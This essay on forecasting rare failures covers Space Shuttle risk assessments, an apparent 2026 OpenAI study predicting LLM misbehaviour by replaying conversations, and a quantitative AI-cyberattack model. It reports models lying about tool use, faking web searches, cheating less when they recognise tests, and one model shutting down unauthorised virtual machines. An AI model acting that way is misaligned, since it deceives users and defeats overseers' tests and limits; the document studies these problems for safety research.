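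The estimate based on past solid-rocket failures was partly lucky, though, because it was somewhat too high for the boosters and this happened to offset a danger it left out. NASA launched 270 boosters on 135 flights, and one of them destroyed a Shuttle. If 1 in 50 boosters failed, NASA would have expected five or six failures, with only a 3% chance of one or none. At 1 in 100, that chance was 25%. Columbia was lost to foam from the fuel tank, a danger that a count of solid-rocket failures doesn't include.

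The main engines had no such long record, and estimates of their risk differed even more. The manufacturer's engineers put the chance of failure at 1 in 10,000, NASA's engineers at 1 in 300, NASA's managers at 1 in 100,000, and an independent consultant at 1 or 2 in 100. Feynman used the engines' history of about 16 serious failures in 250,000 seconds of running. Only three of these came in the second half, but he thought it reasonable to expect at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds. At 500 seconds per mission, that is 1 in 500 per engine per mission. No Shuttle was lost to an engine failure in 135 flights, but this doesn't show who was right, because even a risk of 2 in 100 per flight would have left a 6.5% chance of no such loss.

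### Risk assessments after Challenger

Paté-Cornell and Dillon report that NASA's review after the accident expanded its list of critical items, the parts whose failure could destroy the vehicle or end the mission, from 2,369 entries to 4,686. The list didn't show which parts were likely to fail. Two trial PRAs then found several failure scenarios that the earlier analyses had missed.

| PRA | Scope | Estimated risk per flight |
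|---|---|---|
| For the 1989 Galileo launch | Ascent only | 1 in 78 (median) |
| 1995 | First attempt at a whole mission | 1 in 131 (range 1 in 76 to 1 in 230) |
| 1998 | Limited | 1 in 234 |
| 2006 | Whole mission | 1 in 67 (range 1 in 45 to 1 in 100) |
| 2009 | Whole mission, with repair in orbit and crew rescue | 1 in 85 (range 1 in 59 to 1 in 123) |

Two numbers given by Benjamin and colleagues look like misprints. They date the figure of 1 in 131 to 1985, but Paté-Cornell and Dillon date the first comprehensive PRA to 1995, and 1 in 131 lies in the middle of that PRA's range. Benjamin and colleagues also give 1 in 161 as one end of the range for the full PRAs, where NASA's slides have 1 in 61.

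NASA flew 110 missions after Challenger and lost one. The chance of at least one loss in those flights was 76% under the Galileo estimate, 57% under the 1995 estimate and 38% under the 1998 estimate, so the record gives little reason to prefer any of them. In *2009 Space Shuttle Probabilistic Risk Assessment Overview*, Hamlin, Canga and colleagues say that their estimate of 1 in 85 agrees well with the record at the time, two losses in 129 flights. That agreement doesn't test a prediction, because the nearly 200 people who had worked on the model knew how both Shuttles had been lost. The 2009 estimate is also for an improved vehicle, which should have been safer than the historical average.

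The analysts for the 1995 PRA had too little money to cover everything, and they left out, among other things, micrometeoroid strikes on anything other than the heat-shield tiles. In the 2009 PRA, micrometeoroids and orbital debris were the largest single risk, at 1 in 277 per flight and 31% of the total.

The flight software was another late addition. Orr (2015), in *Space Shuttle Flight Software Potential Loss of Crew Errors*, reports that it became the sixth-largest risk, at 1 in 4,400, and that analysts later estimated it at 1 in 600 for the first flight. In September 1981, while astronauts were training for the second mission in a simulator, all four main computers froze at once. They were running the same program, which contained an error that had also been present on the first mission. The error took effect only if the third engine failed about one second after the second engine did,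 a combination that few testers would have thought to try. Ten seconds later, the backup system took over.

### Recalculating the early flights

Near the end of the programme, NASA used its best PRA to estimate the risk of earlier Shuttle flights. Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, calculated the risk at important points from the first flight onwards, using what engineers had learned in 30 years. According to Boyer (2017), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)*, the analysts started with the final Shuttle and its PRA, removed the latest improvement, recalculated the risk, and continued backwards in the same way.

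| Point in the programme | Risk of losing the crew |
|---|---|
| First flight | 1 in 12 |
| Challenger's last flight | 1 in 10 |
| After the boosters were redesigned | 1 in 17 |
| Before a change to the tank's foam | 1 in 38 |
| After that change | 1 in 21 |
| Before the loss of Columbia | 1 in 47 |
| After the improvements that followed | 1 in 73 |
| Last flights | 1 in 90 |

*First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy* (Pearlman, 2011) summarises a newspaper report of an earlier version of these estimates, which put the risk at 1 in 9 for the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for the next 16. The estimated risk fell slightly before Challenger, whereas in the later version it rose slightly. Differences that small are within the error of the method.

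If the risk was about 1 in 10 per flight, NASA had only an 8% chance of completing its first 24 flights without a loss. According to the abstract of *Using Bayesian Estimation to Quantify the Risks of Spaceflight*, a simple frequency can overstate the risk when there have been few flights, as after Challenger. That is true in general, but NASA's later estimate implies that the simple frequency in 1986, one loss in 25 flights, understated the risk.

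The risk also rose at times. In the late 1990s NASA stopped using Freon to apply the foam on the fuel tank. More debris then struck the Shuttle during launch, and the calculated risk of losing the crew rose by about 80%. The flights kept succeeding, so anyone who estimated the risk by counting successes would have lowered their estimate when the calculated risk had gone up. Hamlin found that risk also increased when managers traded safety margin for performance.

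Flight experience alone did little to reduce the Shuttle's risk, which hardly changed over the first 25 flights because nobody had dealt with its main causes. Most of the later improvement came in steps after the Challenger and Columbia accidents.

Compared with the recalculated risk, the PRAs of the 1990s were far too optimistic. The 1995 figure was less than a third of that risk, and the 1998 figure was between a sixth and an eleventh, depending on whether the comparison uses the risk before or after the foam change. Williams, Ross and Nieberding, in *A Prognostic Launch Vehicle Probability of Failure Assessment Methodology for Conceptual Systems*, attribute much of this optimism to leaving out human causes, such as poor testing and unchecked mistakes, which they found behind most past launch failures. They devised a method that scores a programme on such causes and tried it on the Titan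 IV rocket with a Centaur upper stage. It gave a failure probability of 4.5%, against an actual rate of 6.7%. The estimate was close, but it covered only one rocket, and the scores for particular causes were badly off.

Cross and Vesely give a different reason in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*. Analysts usually model a mature vehicle, whose early faults engineers have already found and fixed, but a new vehicle still has its early faults.

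### Measuring what the analysts didn't know

Benjamin and colleagues wanted to know how much of the early risk came from unknown and underappreciated risks. They started with the recalculated list of accident scenarios for the first flight, which adds up to 1 in 12, and estimated what the total would have been if neither accident had happened. To do this, they replaced the high early probabilities of the two scenarios that destroyed Challenger and Columbia with values from the end of the programme, roughly 1 in 1,000 each. The total fell to about 1 in 42.

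Repeating this for later flights gave two curves, one for the full risk and one for the part that a thorough PRA could supposedly have found at the time. The full risk was about five times the knowable part just before Challenger's last flight, and about three times before the 87th flight, in 1997.

For uncrewed rockets they had no detailed PRAs to rerun, so they compared failure rates early and late in each programme. Engineers developed the Soviet Molniya and Soyuz rockets in great haste, and the early risk of these rockets was about ten times the risk from known causes. The ratio was three for the American Atlas and about one for the Delta, whose designers had started from the Thor, which failed on five of its first ten launches, and replaced the parts that had proved unreliable.

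In all four programmes the total risk fell at a similar rate, which Benjamin and colleagues describe with the curve

risk on flight x ≈ initial risk × e^(−0.018x)

This halves the risk about every 40 flights. They attribute the shared rate to a shared policy of removing each hidden danger as soon as it was discovered.

### A margin for missing risks

From these histories they derived a table for adjusting the PRA of a vehicle that hasn't flown yet. The margin ratio is the risk missing from the model divided by the risk in it, so

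total risk = modelled risk × (1 + margin ratio)

| Margin ratio | Conditions | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At least 125 flights of the same or an equivalent system, with signs that the risk has levelled off | All four programmes after 125 flights |
| About 1 | New system, little time pressure, safety ahead of cost and schedule, inclusive management, familiar technology | Delta, first 75 flights |
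| About 2 | Moderate time pressure, cost and schedule at least as important as safety, fairly hierarchical management, new technology | Atlas, first 75 flights |
| About 2 | Significant time pressure and new technology, but safety comes first and management is inclusive | Shuttle, if safety had been the top priority |
| About 4 | Significant time pressure, cost or schedule at least as important as safety, fairly hierarchical management, new technology | Shuttle, first 75 flights, with some support from reactors and studies of human error |
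| Up to 9 | Extreme time pressure, cost or schedule well ahead of safety, very hierarchical management, technology well beyond the organisation's experience | Molniya and Soyuz, first 75 flights |

"New technology" here also includes new combinations of old technology, designs scaled up beyond what the organisation understands, and parts so tightly connected that one failure spreads to others. The Atlas row may contain a misprint, since its wording suggests that the design was meant not to involve new technology.

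Suppose a PRA estimates the chance of losing a new spacecraft at 1 in 1,000 per flight, and the spacecraft's developer works under the conditions in the fifth row. The missing risk is four times the modelled risk, so the total risk is 5 in 1,000, or 1 in 200. If NASA required a total risk no higher than 1 in 200, the developer would have to get the modelled risk down to 1 in 1,000.

Benjamin and colleagues use a ratio rather than a fixed addition because fixing a known problem often removes unknown ones too. After Columbia, NASA began to photograph the Shuttle's surface in orbit to look for damage from foam, and the same pictures could reveal damage from micrometeoroids. Benjamin and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't hold for narrow repairs. If the developer in the example halves the modelled risk by replacing one bad valve, the formula halves the total as well, from 1 in 200 to 1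 in 400. But if replacing the valve doesn't affect the risks missing from the model, the true total falls only to about 1 in 220.

### How well the margins hold up

The factor of five depends on an assumption about what an analyst could have known in 1986. Benjamin and colleagues assume that a good PRA would have given the boosters roughly the same low risk as after their redesign. An analyst who relied on the record of other rockets would have given each booster a risk of 1 in 100, or 1 in 50 per flight for the two together. That alone would have doubled the knowable risk from about 1 in 50 to 1 in 25 and reduced the factor from five to two and a half.

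John Shannon, the Shuttle's programme manager, said of the early risk that "there was no way to know at the time". That is fair for the exact figure, but Weatherwax had come within a factor of four of it before Challenger's last flight. The danger that destroyed Columbia was also known. Two years before the accident, Paté-Cornell and Dillon wrote that analysts could miss the connection between foam breaking off the tank and damage to the heat shield, because one NASA centre managed the tank and another the tiles. Much of the margin therefore covers warnings that people didn't act on.

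The recalculated risks may also be too high, because the analysts knew which two scenarios had ended in disaster. The curve that Benjamin and colleagues fitted to the Shuttle predicts about 6.5 losses over 135 flights, with around a 4% chance of two or fewer. This mismatch isn't decisive, because NASA might well have ended the programme after a third or fourth accident, in which case the Shuttle could have reached 135 flights only with fairly good luck.

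The table uses very few cases. Each ratio above zero comes from a single space programme, and the second entry for a ratio of 2 comes from a hypothetical Shuttle programme that put safety first. The table lists Delta with a ratio of about 1, but Benjamin and colleagues say elsewhere that its early risk was about equal to its known risk, which would make the ratio 0. They also cite evidence from other fields, where early failure rates were up to 12 times the mature rate for some industrial and aircraft equipment and up to 6 times for Army systems. They halve both figures to allow for better technology, an adjustment taken from the Shuttle.

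I would trust the estimate that risk halves every 40 flights even less for a safer vehicle. The four programmes had initial failure rates between 13% and 72% on the fitted curves, so failures soon exposed hidden faults. A spacecraft with a true initial risk of 1 in 200 would have only about a one-in-seven chance of an accident in its first 40 flights. Unless near misses exposed its faults, engineers would have little to fix, and the risk might hardly fall.

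Even so, the evidence for adding some margin is good. In these programmes the early risk was never clearly below the known part, and Cross and Vesely report that PRAs of new launch vehicles in general also underestimate risk. The size of the margin is much less certain. For a modelled risk of 1 in 1,000, ratios of unmodelled to modelled risk from 1 to 9 give total risks from 1 in 500 to 1 in 100, and the choice of ratio depends on how the developer's managers rank safety against the schedule.

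None of the ratios in the table would have brought the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000 close to the 1 in 10 risk that NASA later calculated for Challenger's last flight. A margin ratio of 4 raises the estimate to 1 in 20,000, which is still 2,000 times lower than NASA's figure.

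## Simulating an AI release and checking the forecast afterwards

NASA took 30 years to fly the 135 missions that tested its risk estimates. A widely used AI model writes more than 135 replies every second, so its developer can check a forecast about a common kind of misbehaviour within weeks. In June 2026, OpenAI published a test of this idea, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues replayed old ChatGPT conversations with newer models, forecast how often each model would misbehave, and compared the forecasts with what happened after release.

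### Replaying old conversations

Suppose OpenAI is about to replace model Y with model X. Researchers randomly sample users' messages from recent conversations with Y. They delete everything after each sampled message and have X write the next reply.

An automated audit then searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that aren't yet on the researchers' list. The researchers add anything important and write a grader for each item on the list. A grader is a set of instructions, fixed once written, that an AI model follows to label replies. The share of X's replies that a grader flags is the forecast for that behaviour. After release, the researchers run the same graders on real conversations with X and compare the two rates.

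The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases: GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The researchers tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involved harmful content, such as hate speech or help with violence, and most of the others were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the result of a web search. The researchers left out business customers, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They also left out developers who use the models through OpenAI's programming interface or its coding agent, Codex. The forecasts therefore describe ordinary ChatGPT use better than use of the models as a whole.

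### How the forecasts did

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with two simpler methods. One used OpenAI's existing pre-release tests, which consist of prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The other assumed that each new model would misbehave as often as the one before it.

The simulation did well at predicting the direction of large changes. In 13 cases, the rate of some kind of harmful content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of them, and the existing tests in 7. Three of the tests' six misses were for extremist content. No model had failed any of the extremist content tests, so they predicted no change. In the other ten cases, the simulation was right nine times and the tests seven. For the 14 smaller changes, the tests did slightly better, getting nine right to the simulation's eight.

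The forecast rates also had a correlation of 0.91 with the actual rates on a logarithmic scale, across 60 forecasts for three models. This is weaker evidence of accuracy than it sounds, because some kinds of misbehaviour are far more common than others. GPT-5.4 presented made-up facts as true about 150 times as often as it remarked in its reasoning that it was being tested, and any forecast that correctly separates common behaviours from rare ones will have a high correlation. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation calculated from the published rates is 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates as the forecast. The median error is a factor of about 1.5 for both methods.

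The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Remarking that it is being tested | 10.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 |
| Hate speech | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 268 | 127 | 322 |
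| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Calculator hacking is when a model uses the web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted that this behavior would become six times rarer, but it became three times more common. The forecast was too low by a factor of 21, and a developer who relied on it would have thought the problem nearly solved. Williams and colleagues say that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the current method.

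They scored each forecast by how probable it made the actual outcome:

score = −[q × ln(p) + (1 − q) × ln(1 − p)]

Here p is the forecast rate and q is the rate the graders later found, and a lower score is better. The simulation scored better than assuming unchanged rates on 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse. Its large advantage on lying about tools almost exactly offset its large disadvantage on made-up facts, and calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining difference.

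The simulation was more useful when rates changed a lot. It had the smaller error for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the other 9. A developer can't use this to decide which forecasts to trust, because nobody knows before release which rates will change.

The audit for new kinds of misbehaviour has had one success. It would have found calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1, before release. However, OpenAI ran this test after the release, and the behaviour was fairly common.

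### What was blind and what was not

OpenAI's research announcement, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), describes the GPT-5.4 forecasts as pre-registered. According to the paper, the researchers registered a set of forecasts in March 2026, before release. In April, after release, they made the simulation more realistic and registered a new set. Nobody on the team had yet seen the outcomes, so the second set was blind, but it was not made entirely before release. After seeing the outcomes, the researchers found and corrected two errors in the figures for the simpler methods. Both corrections made the simulation look worse by comparison.

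| Version | Better than unchanged rates | Better than existing tests |
|---|---|---|
| March, before release | 11 of 20 (p = 0.64) | 7 of 9 (p = 0.13) |
| April, blind to outcomes | 12 of 20 (p = 0.20) | 8 of 9 (p = 0.006) |
| Final, corrected | 11 of 20 (p = 0.66) | 6 of 9 (p = 0.047) |

The p-value is the chance of an average result at least this favourable if the two methods were equally good. The forecasts made before release did not clearly beat either alternative. The final comparison with the existing tests passes the usual 5% threshold, but Williams and colleagues say it should not count as confirmation, because they made the last corrections after seeing the outcomes. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective from the start.

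That history is unusually open, and it lets a reader see how much the result depends on small decisions.

### Where the errors came from

A forecast can fail because users start asking for different things, or because the simulated environment differs from the real product. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues waited until GPT-5.4 was in use and then simulated it on its own conversations. The ratio of forecast to outcome splits into two parts:

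forecast / actual = (forecast / simulation on new conversations) × (simulation on new conversations / actual)

The left-hand part measures the effect of using old conversations, and the right-hand part that of the artificial environment. The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5, so the environment must account for at least a factor of eight in the calculator-hacking error. The researchers suspect the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the live product, and say they have since fixed this.

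A developer can also measure some of this error before release by simulating a model whose real rate is known. When the researchers replayed GPT-5.2 on its own conversations, it produced 37.6 harassing replies per 100,000, a third below its real rate of 56. Raising the GPT-5.4 forecast of 36.5 in the same proportion gives 54, much closer to the actual 63. Across all nine kinds of harmful content with the necessary figures, this correction cuts the median error from a factor of about 1.5 to 1.25. Nine cases examined afterwards are weak evidence, and the correction works only if the next model's error resembles the last one's. But a similar error in both models helps explain why the simulation predicted directions better than rates. The direction forecasts compared two simulated models, so an error common to both cancelled out.

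The rates often varied more over the weeks under a single model than they changed from one release to the next, although updates to the models' standing instructions may explain part of this. The researchers used conversations from long periods and later concluded that the most recent ones would probably have been better. They measured GPT-5.4's actual rates between 7 and 21 days after release, so the results provide little evidence of how accurate a forecast remains after six months.

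### Models that recognise tests

Unlike a pump, an AI model may behave better when it is being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the conversations it classifies as real and 0.01% of those it classifies as tests. If it classifies every test correctly, the tests will show a misbehaviour rate of 0.01%, about a hundredth of the rate in real use.

Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 complete conversations, asked whether each came from a test or from real use, and measured how often it was right.

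| Source | Classified as a test | Reasoning about oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.1% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 62% |
| Tests for gaming the grader | 100% | 76% |
| A public coding test (SWE-Bench) | 100% | 29% |

In the invented example, a model that identified 5.1% of simulated conversations as tests would show a misbehaviour rate of about 0.95%, almost the same as in real use. This is a considerable advantage over traditional tests, which the model usually recognised from obvious clues such as exam-style questions.

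The totals could look equal even if a model recognised the few simulated conversations in which it could do serious harm, because so few conversations would barely change the overall figure. The experiment also had GPT-5.2 continue its own conversations. In a real forecast, the new model continues a conversation in which an older model wrote the earlier replies, and a capable model might notice the change of style. The GPT-5.4 forecast is somewhat reassuring because the model remarked on being tested about as rarely in simulation as in real use, but a model can notice that it is being tested without saying so.

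There is good evidence that recognising a test can change a model's behaviour. According to the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, when Anthropic suppressed some of the internal features that Claude Sonnet 4.5 used to represent fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned tests less and misbehaved more. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an experiment with a task designed to tempt models into cheating. Claude Fable 5.2, a newer Anthropic model, cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line reduced its predecessor's cheating only from 57% to 53%. The experiment used one task and took a few days, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

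Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in similar real situations, where an agent meets a warning or restriction and has to decide what to do. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for changed its success rate substantially, and telling it a false purpose changed the rate in the opposite direction. A developer therefore can't correct a test result by assuming that models always behave more safely when they recognize a test.

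Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reports that within a few months Chinese models went from almost never recognising when they were being tested to doing so nearly as often as American models. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the testing company Apollo found little misbehaviour. But Transformer reports that Apollo said the model recognised tests so often that this result was not substantial evidence either way.

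### The same graders before and after

Misbehaviour is harder to confirm independently than melted reactor fuel, because the same graders produce both the forecast and the rate measured after release. A grader that misses half of all lies will halve both numbers, so the forecast will look just as accurate. The comparison tests whether the simulation resembles real use, but it provides almost no evidence of whether the graders recognise misbehaviour.

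False alarms matter most for rare behaviour. A grader that wrongly flags one reply in 10,000 will flag about ten per 100,000 even if the behaviour never occurs. The reported rates for five of the 20 behaviours in GPT-5.4 were lower than that, so those figures are informative only if the graders' false-alarm rates were much lower than one in 10,000.

Grader errors also don't cancel if they affect one model more than another. In a similar exercise for GPT-5.5, some kinds of dishonesty rose while others fell, and OpenAI suggested that its graders might be raising more false alarms for one of the models. *GPT 5.5*, a review of OpenAI's safety documentation for the model, grants this possibility but argues that a developer who hasn't had time to investigate should assume the worst. That is the right rule for a release decision, since otherwise a developer could dismiss any bad forecast by blaming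 the grader.

Many of the graders also read the model's written reasoning. A grader can tell that a model knew a claim was false if the model wrote that before answering. OpenAI acknowledges that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor. If a model writes down less of what it is doing, the forecast and the later measurement could both fall even if its behaviour doesn't change.

Outsiders have had little chance to check any of this. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (November 2026), the research group Transluce says it will spend six weeks at OpenAI examining how well the company's internal alignment tests capture deception and similar behaviour.

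### Simulating an agent's tools

An agent edits files, runs programs and sends requests to other computers, perhaps hundreds of times in one task. Researchers can't easily restore everything as it was when the original task ran. They also can't let an unreleased model act on live systems, because it could cause the harm they want to forecast.

Williams and colleagues used a second AI model to simulate the tools. When the agent ran a command, this simulator wrote the response the real system would probably have given. They gave the simulator a record of the original task, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past commands and responses, and read-only access to network services.

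The researchers tested this on about 120,000 coding tasks by OpenAI's own staff. A third model, acting as judge, compared a real and a simulated version of the same final stage and had to pick the real one. It chose the simulated version 11.6% of the time without the extra information and 49.5% of the time with all of it, almost the 50% expected from guessing. This result is less general than it looks, because the judge was based on GPT-5.4 and the researchers improved the simulator against that judge over eight rounds. A more capable agent might spot flaws that the judge missed.

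GPT-5.4's misbehaviour rates in the simulation were close to its real rates. This is more useful evidence, but the simulated model was already in use. Williams and colleagues also give forecasts for GPT-5.5, which was more misaligned in most categories, but do not compare them with its later behaviour.

OpenAI has kept using the method. Before releasing GPT-5.5, it replayed recent GPT-5.4 conversations with the new model, and warned that both user traffic and its own processing change over time. OpenAI found that in coding tasks GPT-5.6 went beyond what users had asked for more often than GPT-5.5 did, though still rarely. In one case, a user had authorised the deletion of three virtual machines. The model couldn't find them, chose three others without asking, and shut down the work running on them. *How we measure alignment* (OpenAI, December 2026) lists deployment simulation among the company's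 current methods. These uses show that OpenAI finds the forecasts helpful, but evidence of their accuracy still comes mainly from the June study of ordinary chat.

### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside researchers can't replay private ChatGPT logs, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users agreed to share them in return for free access to older OpenAI models. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three newer models. Their forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private data. The WildChat replays also correctly predicted which of two models would behave better about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

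Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the comparison to five models and found a correlation of 0.65 between forecast and real rates. About 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of 11. This accuracy is enough to separate common problems from rare ones, but not to detect that a problem has doubled. Errors were about 37 times larger for six behaviours connected with agents, such as lying about tools or claiming to have finished a task, than for the rest. Two-thirds of the public chat conversations contain no more than two user messages, and 3% contain only a greeting, so they hardly resemble a long coding task.

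The public data do allow comparisons between companies. Sheahan and Carroll had an OpenAI model judge replies from 15 models made by four developers. Eleven of those models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's automated tool for finding serious misalignment, and the judge and Petri ranked them almost identically. This could mean that everyday conversations reveal a tendency towards serious misbehaviour, or that Petri's overall score largely reflects everyday faults, such as making things up. Sheahan and Carroll don't know which is right, and the answer matters a great deal for using chat data to warn of catastrophe.

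### Harms too rare to appear

If none of 300,000 simulated replies contains a certain harm, the true rate could still be as high as one in 100,000, by the rule of three. At a billion replies a day, that rate would mean 10,000 harmful replies daily. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages.

The detection limit is higher still for unfamiliar behaviour. Williams and colleagues assumed that they would reliably notice a new kind of misbehaviour only if it appeared at least ten times in the sample. For 700,000 conversations, this gives a threshold of about one in 35,000. At a billion replies a day, a new fault just below that threshold could occur more than 28,000 times daily.

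To support a rate below one in a billion by running more simulations, OpenAI would need three billion clean replies, 10,000 times as many as in the first example. Sampling risky conversations more heavily, then correcting for the oversampling, requires fewer replies. Suppose a harm can occur only in conversations about dangerous chemistry, which make up one in 1,000. If 300,000 replies from that group are clean, the limit is one in 100,000 within the group and one in 100 million overall, which means at most ten harmful replies a day instead of 10,000. But this depends on knowing where the harm can occur. If it can also occur when a user asks for help with a school essay, the sample contains no evidence about that part of the risk.

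### Attackers, new uses and long tasks

The rule of three assumes that the simulated conversations resemble future ones. That is least likely for conversations with people trying to cause harm, because they adapt to the model. Old logs record attacks on the old model, and attackers usually give up on those that fail.

Suppose one request in a million seeks serious help with a weapon, and the old model gives it one time in a hundred. At a billion requests a day, that is ten successes a day. Then someone finds a wording that works on the new model half the time and posts it online, and ten times as many people try, which raises the total to 5,000 a day. A simulation based on last month's conversations could have measured the old rate perfectly and still underestimated the new one by a factor of 500. Attackers may also be underrepresented in the data, since people planning a crime have reasons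 to use temporary chats or to deny OpenAI permission to use their conversations.

Ordinary users also bring harder tasks to a more capable model and make new kinds of requests when they get a new tool. Williams and colleagues studied GPT-5 models that were fairly similar to each other, and they caution that their results are not evidence that the forecasts would stay accurate after a sudden change in what models can do.

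Long tasks add a further difficulty, because the chat forecasts cover only one reply. If an agent has a one-in-10,000 chance of a harmful action at each step, and the steps are independent, it has about a 5% chance of at least one in a 500-step task. Real steps are not independent, because an agent that has decided to get round a restriction may keep trying. Each action can also look harmless when graded alone. In the researchers' preliminary experiments with chat, simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the estimates, but a chat of several turns is much shorter than a task lasting days.

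OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for very long tasks that misbehaved during limited internal use in ways the existing pre-release tests had not revealed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, and added a monitor that follows each task from start to finish. For such models, a small, closely watched release may provide evidence that replaying older conversations cannot.

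### A comparison with driverless cars

Driverless cars have already gone through a similar sequence of simulation and release. In 2021 John Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, reconstructed 72 fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them again with Waymo's software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. Like OpenAI, Waymo was testing a new system in situations recorded with an older one, in this case human drivers, so the recorded crashes couldn't include any caused by a mistake that only the software would make.

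Real driving later supplied evidence on that point. Kristofer Kusano and colleagues, also at Waymo, compared 56.7 million miles without a human driver with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. They found about 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury. This record includes crashes caused by any new kinds of mistake, and police reports and injuries don't depend on Waymo's simulator. But the distance is too short to confirm the claim about fatal crashes. American drivers have a little over one death per 100 million miles, so human drivers would be expected to have fewer than one in 56.7 million miles.

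## Models of catastrophic harm from AI

Nobody can check a forecast of catastrophe within weeks of an AI system's release, so modellers break the harm into steps, as reactor engineers did. SaferAI, a research organisation, published one of the first detailed attempts at this for AI in December 2025. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) describes the method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) applies it to nine kinds of cyberattack. Most of these attacks fall far short of a catastrophe, but cybercrime leaves records, so it is a good area for testing whether such models work.

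### One ransomware model

The method has six steps. The modellers choose scenarios, break each one into parameters, estimate the parameters for a world without AI, choose tests that indicate what an AI can do, estimate how those abilities would change each parameter, and combine the estimates in a simulation.

A scenario combines an attacker, a target and a type of attack. Murray and colleagues count 560 possible combinations for cyberattacks. They kept nine, favouring attacks that were common, realistic and likely to get worse with AI. In one of these, groups of about ten criminals attack firms with 75 to 250 employees. They get in through an unpatched flaw in software that faces the internet, copy the firm's data, encrypt its files and demand a ransom. The expected loss is

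loss per year = groups × attempts per group × chance of success × damage per success

An attack succeeds only if the criminals complete every step. The modellers took the steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' tactics. Their most likely values for the chance of completing each step without AI were 60% for getting in, 50% for running malicious code, 70% for gaining administrator rights, 85% for mapping the network, 65% for spreading to other machines, 90% for collecting files, 90% for keeping control of the malware, 85% for sending the files out and 80% for encrypting the originals. Multiplying these values gives a 6.4% chance that an attack succeeds.

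| Other inputs, without AI | Most likely | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 1 to 40 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 75 to 500 |
| Ransom per successful attack, averaged over all victims | $165,000 | $50,000 to $400,000 |
| Recovery cost per successful attack | $650,000 | $300,000 to $1.5 million |

Multiplying the most likely values gives a loss of about $102 million a year.

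Some of these inputs are rough estimates. For the number of attempts, the modellers calculated 150, 350 and 400 by three different methods, then settled on 200. The two higher figures assumed that one attack in ten succeeds. With the model's own success rate of 6.4%, they would have been about 550 and 625.

### From test scores to probabilities

Nobody has measured how much a given AI raises any of these numbers, so the modellers link each one to either of two public tests. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles, which the modellers rank by how long the fastest human team took. BountyBench has 40 real security flaws from programmes that pay people to find them. The modellers link the number of groups to BountyBench, for example, and the size of the ransom to Cybench, because some of its puzzles involve encryption. They concede that the size of the ransom probably has little to do with either test.

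Experts then consider five tasks of increasing difficulty. For each task, they estimate the parameter's value if the criminals had full access to an AI that could reliably solve that task but none harder. These estimates give a curve relating test score to probability. Once someone has tested a new AI, the modellers can use the curve to estimate its effect.

Murray and colleagues invited 43 cybersecurity experts to take part, and nine agreed. Each expert estimated ten parameters at five levels of difficulty, giving a lowest and highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the range contained the true value. The experts then discussed the results and answered again. One expert gave a value that was a third of the figure for criminals without AI, and another gave the same value for every task regardless of difficulty.

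Each of the simulation's 100,000 runs picks an expert at random, draws a value for each parameter from that expert's ranges, and multiplies the values. The dollar totals below use estimates from language models in place of the experts' own.

| AI available to the criminals | 5th percentile | Most likely | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best AI as of October 2025 | $9 million | $103 million | $1.7 billion |
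| AI that can solve every task in both tests | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

Multiplying the most likely inputs gives a loss of about $260 million with the AI of 2025, two and a half times the $102 million without AI. The most likely loss with AI is only $103 million, but that figure is the peak of a lopsided distribution rather than a product of best guesses, so its closeness to $102 million doesn't show that AI added almost nothing.

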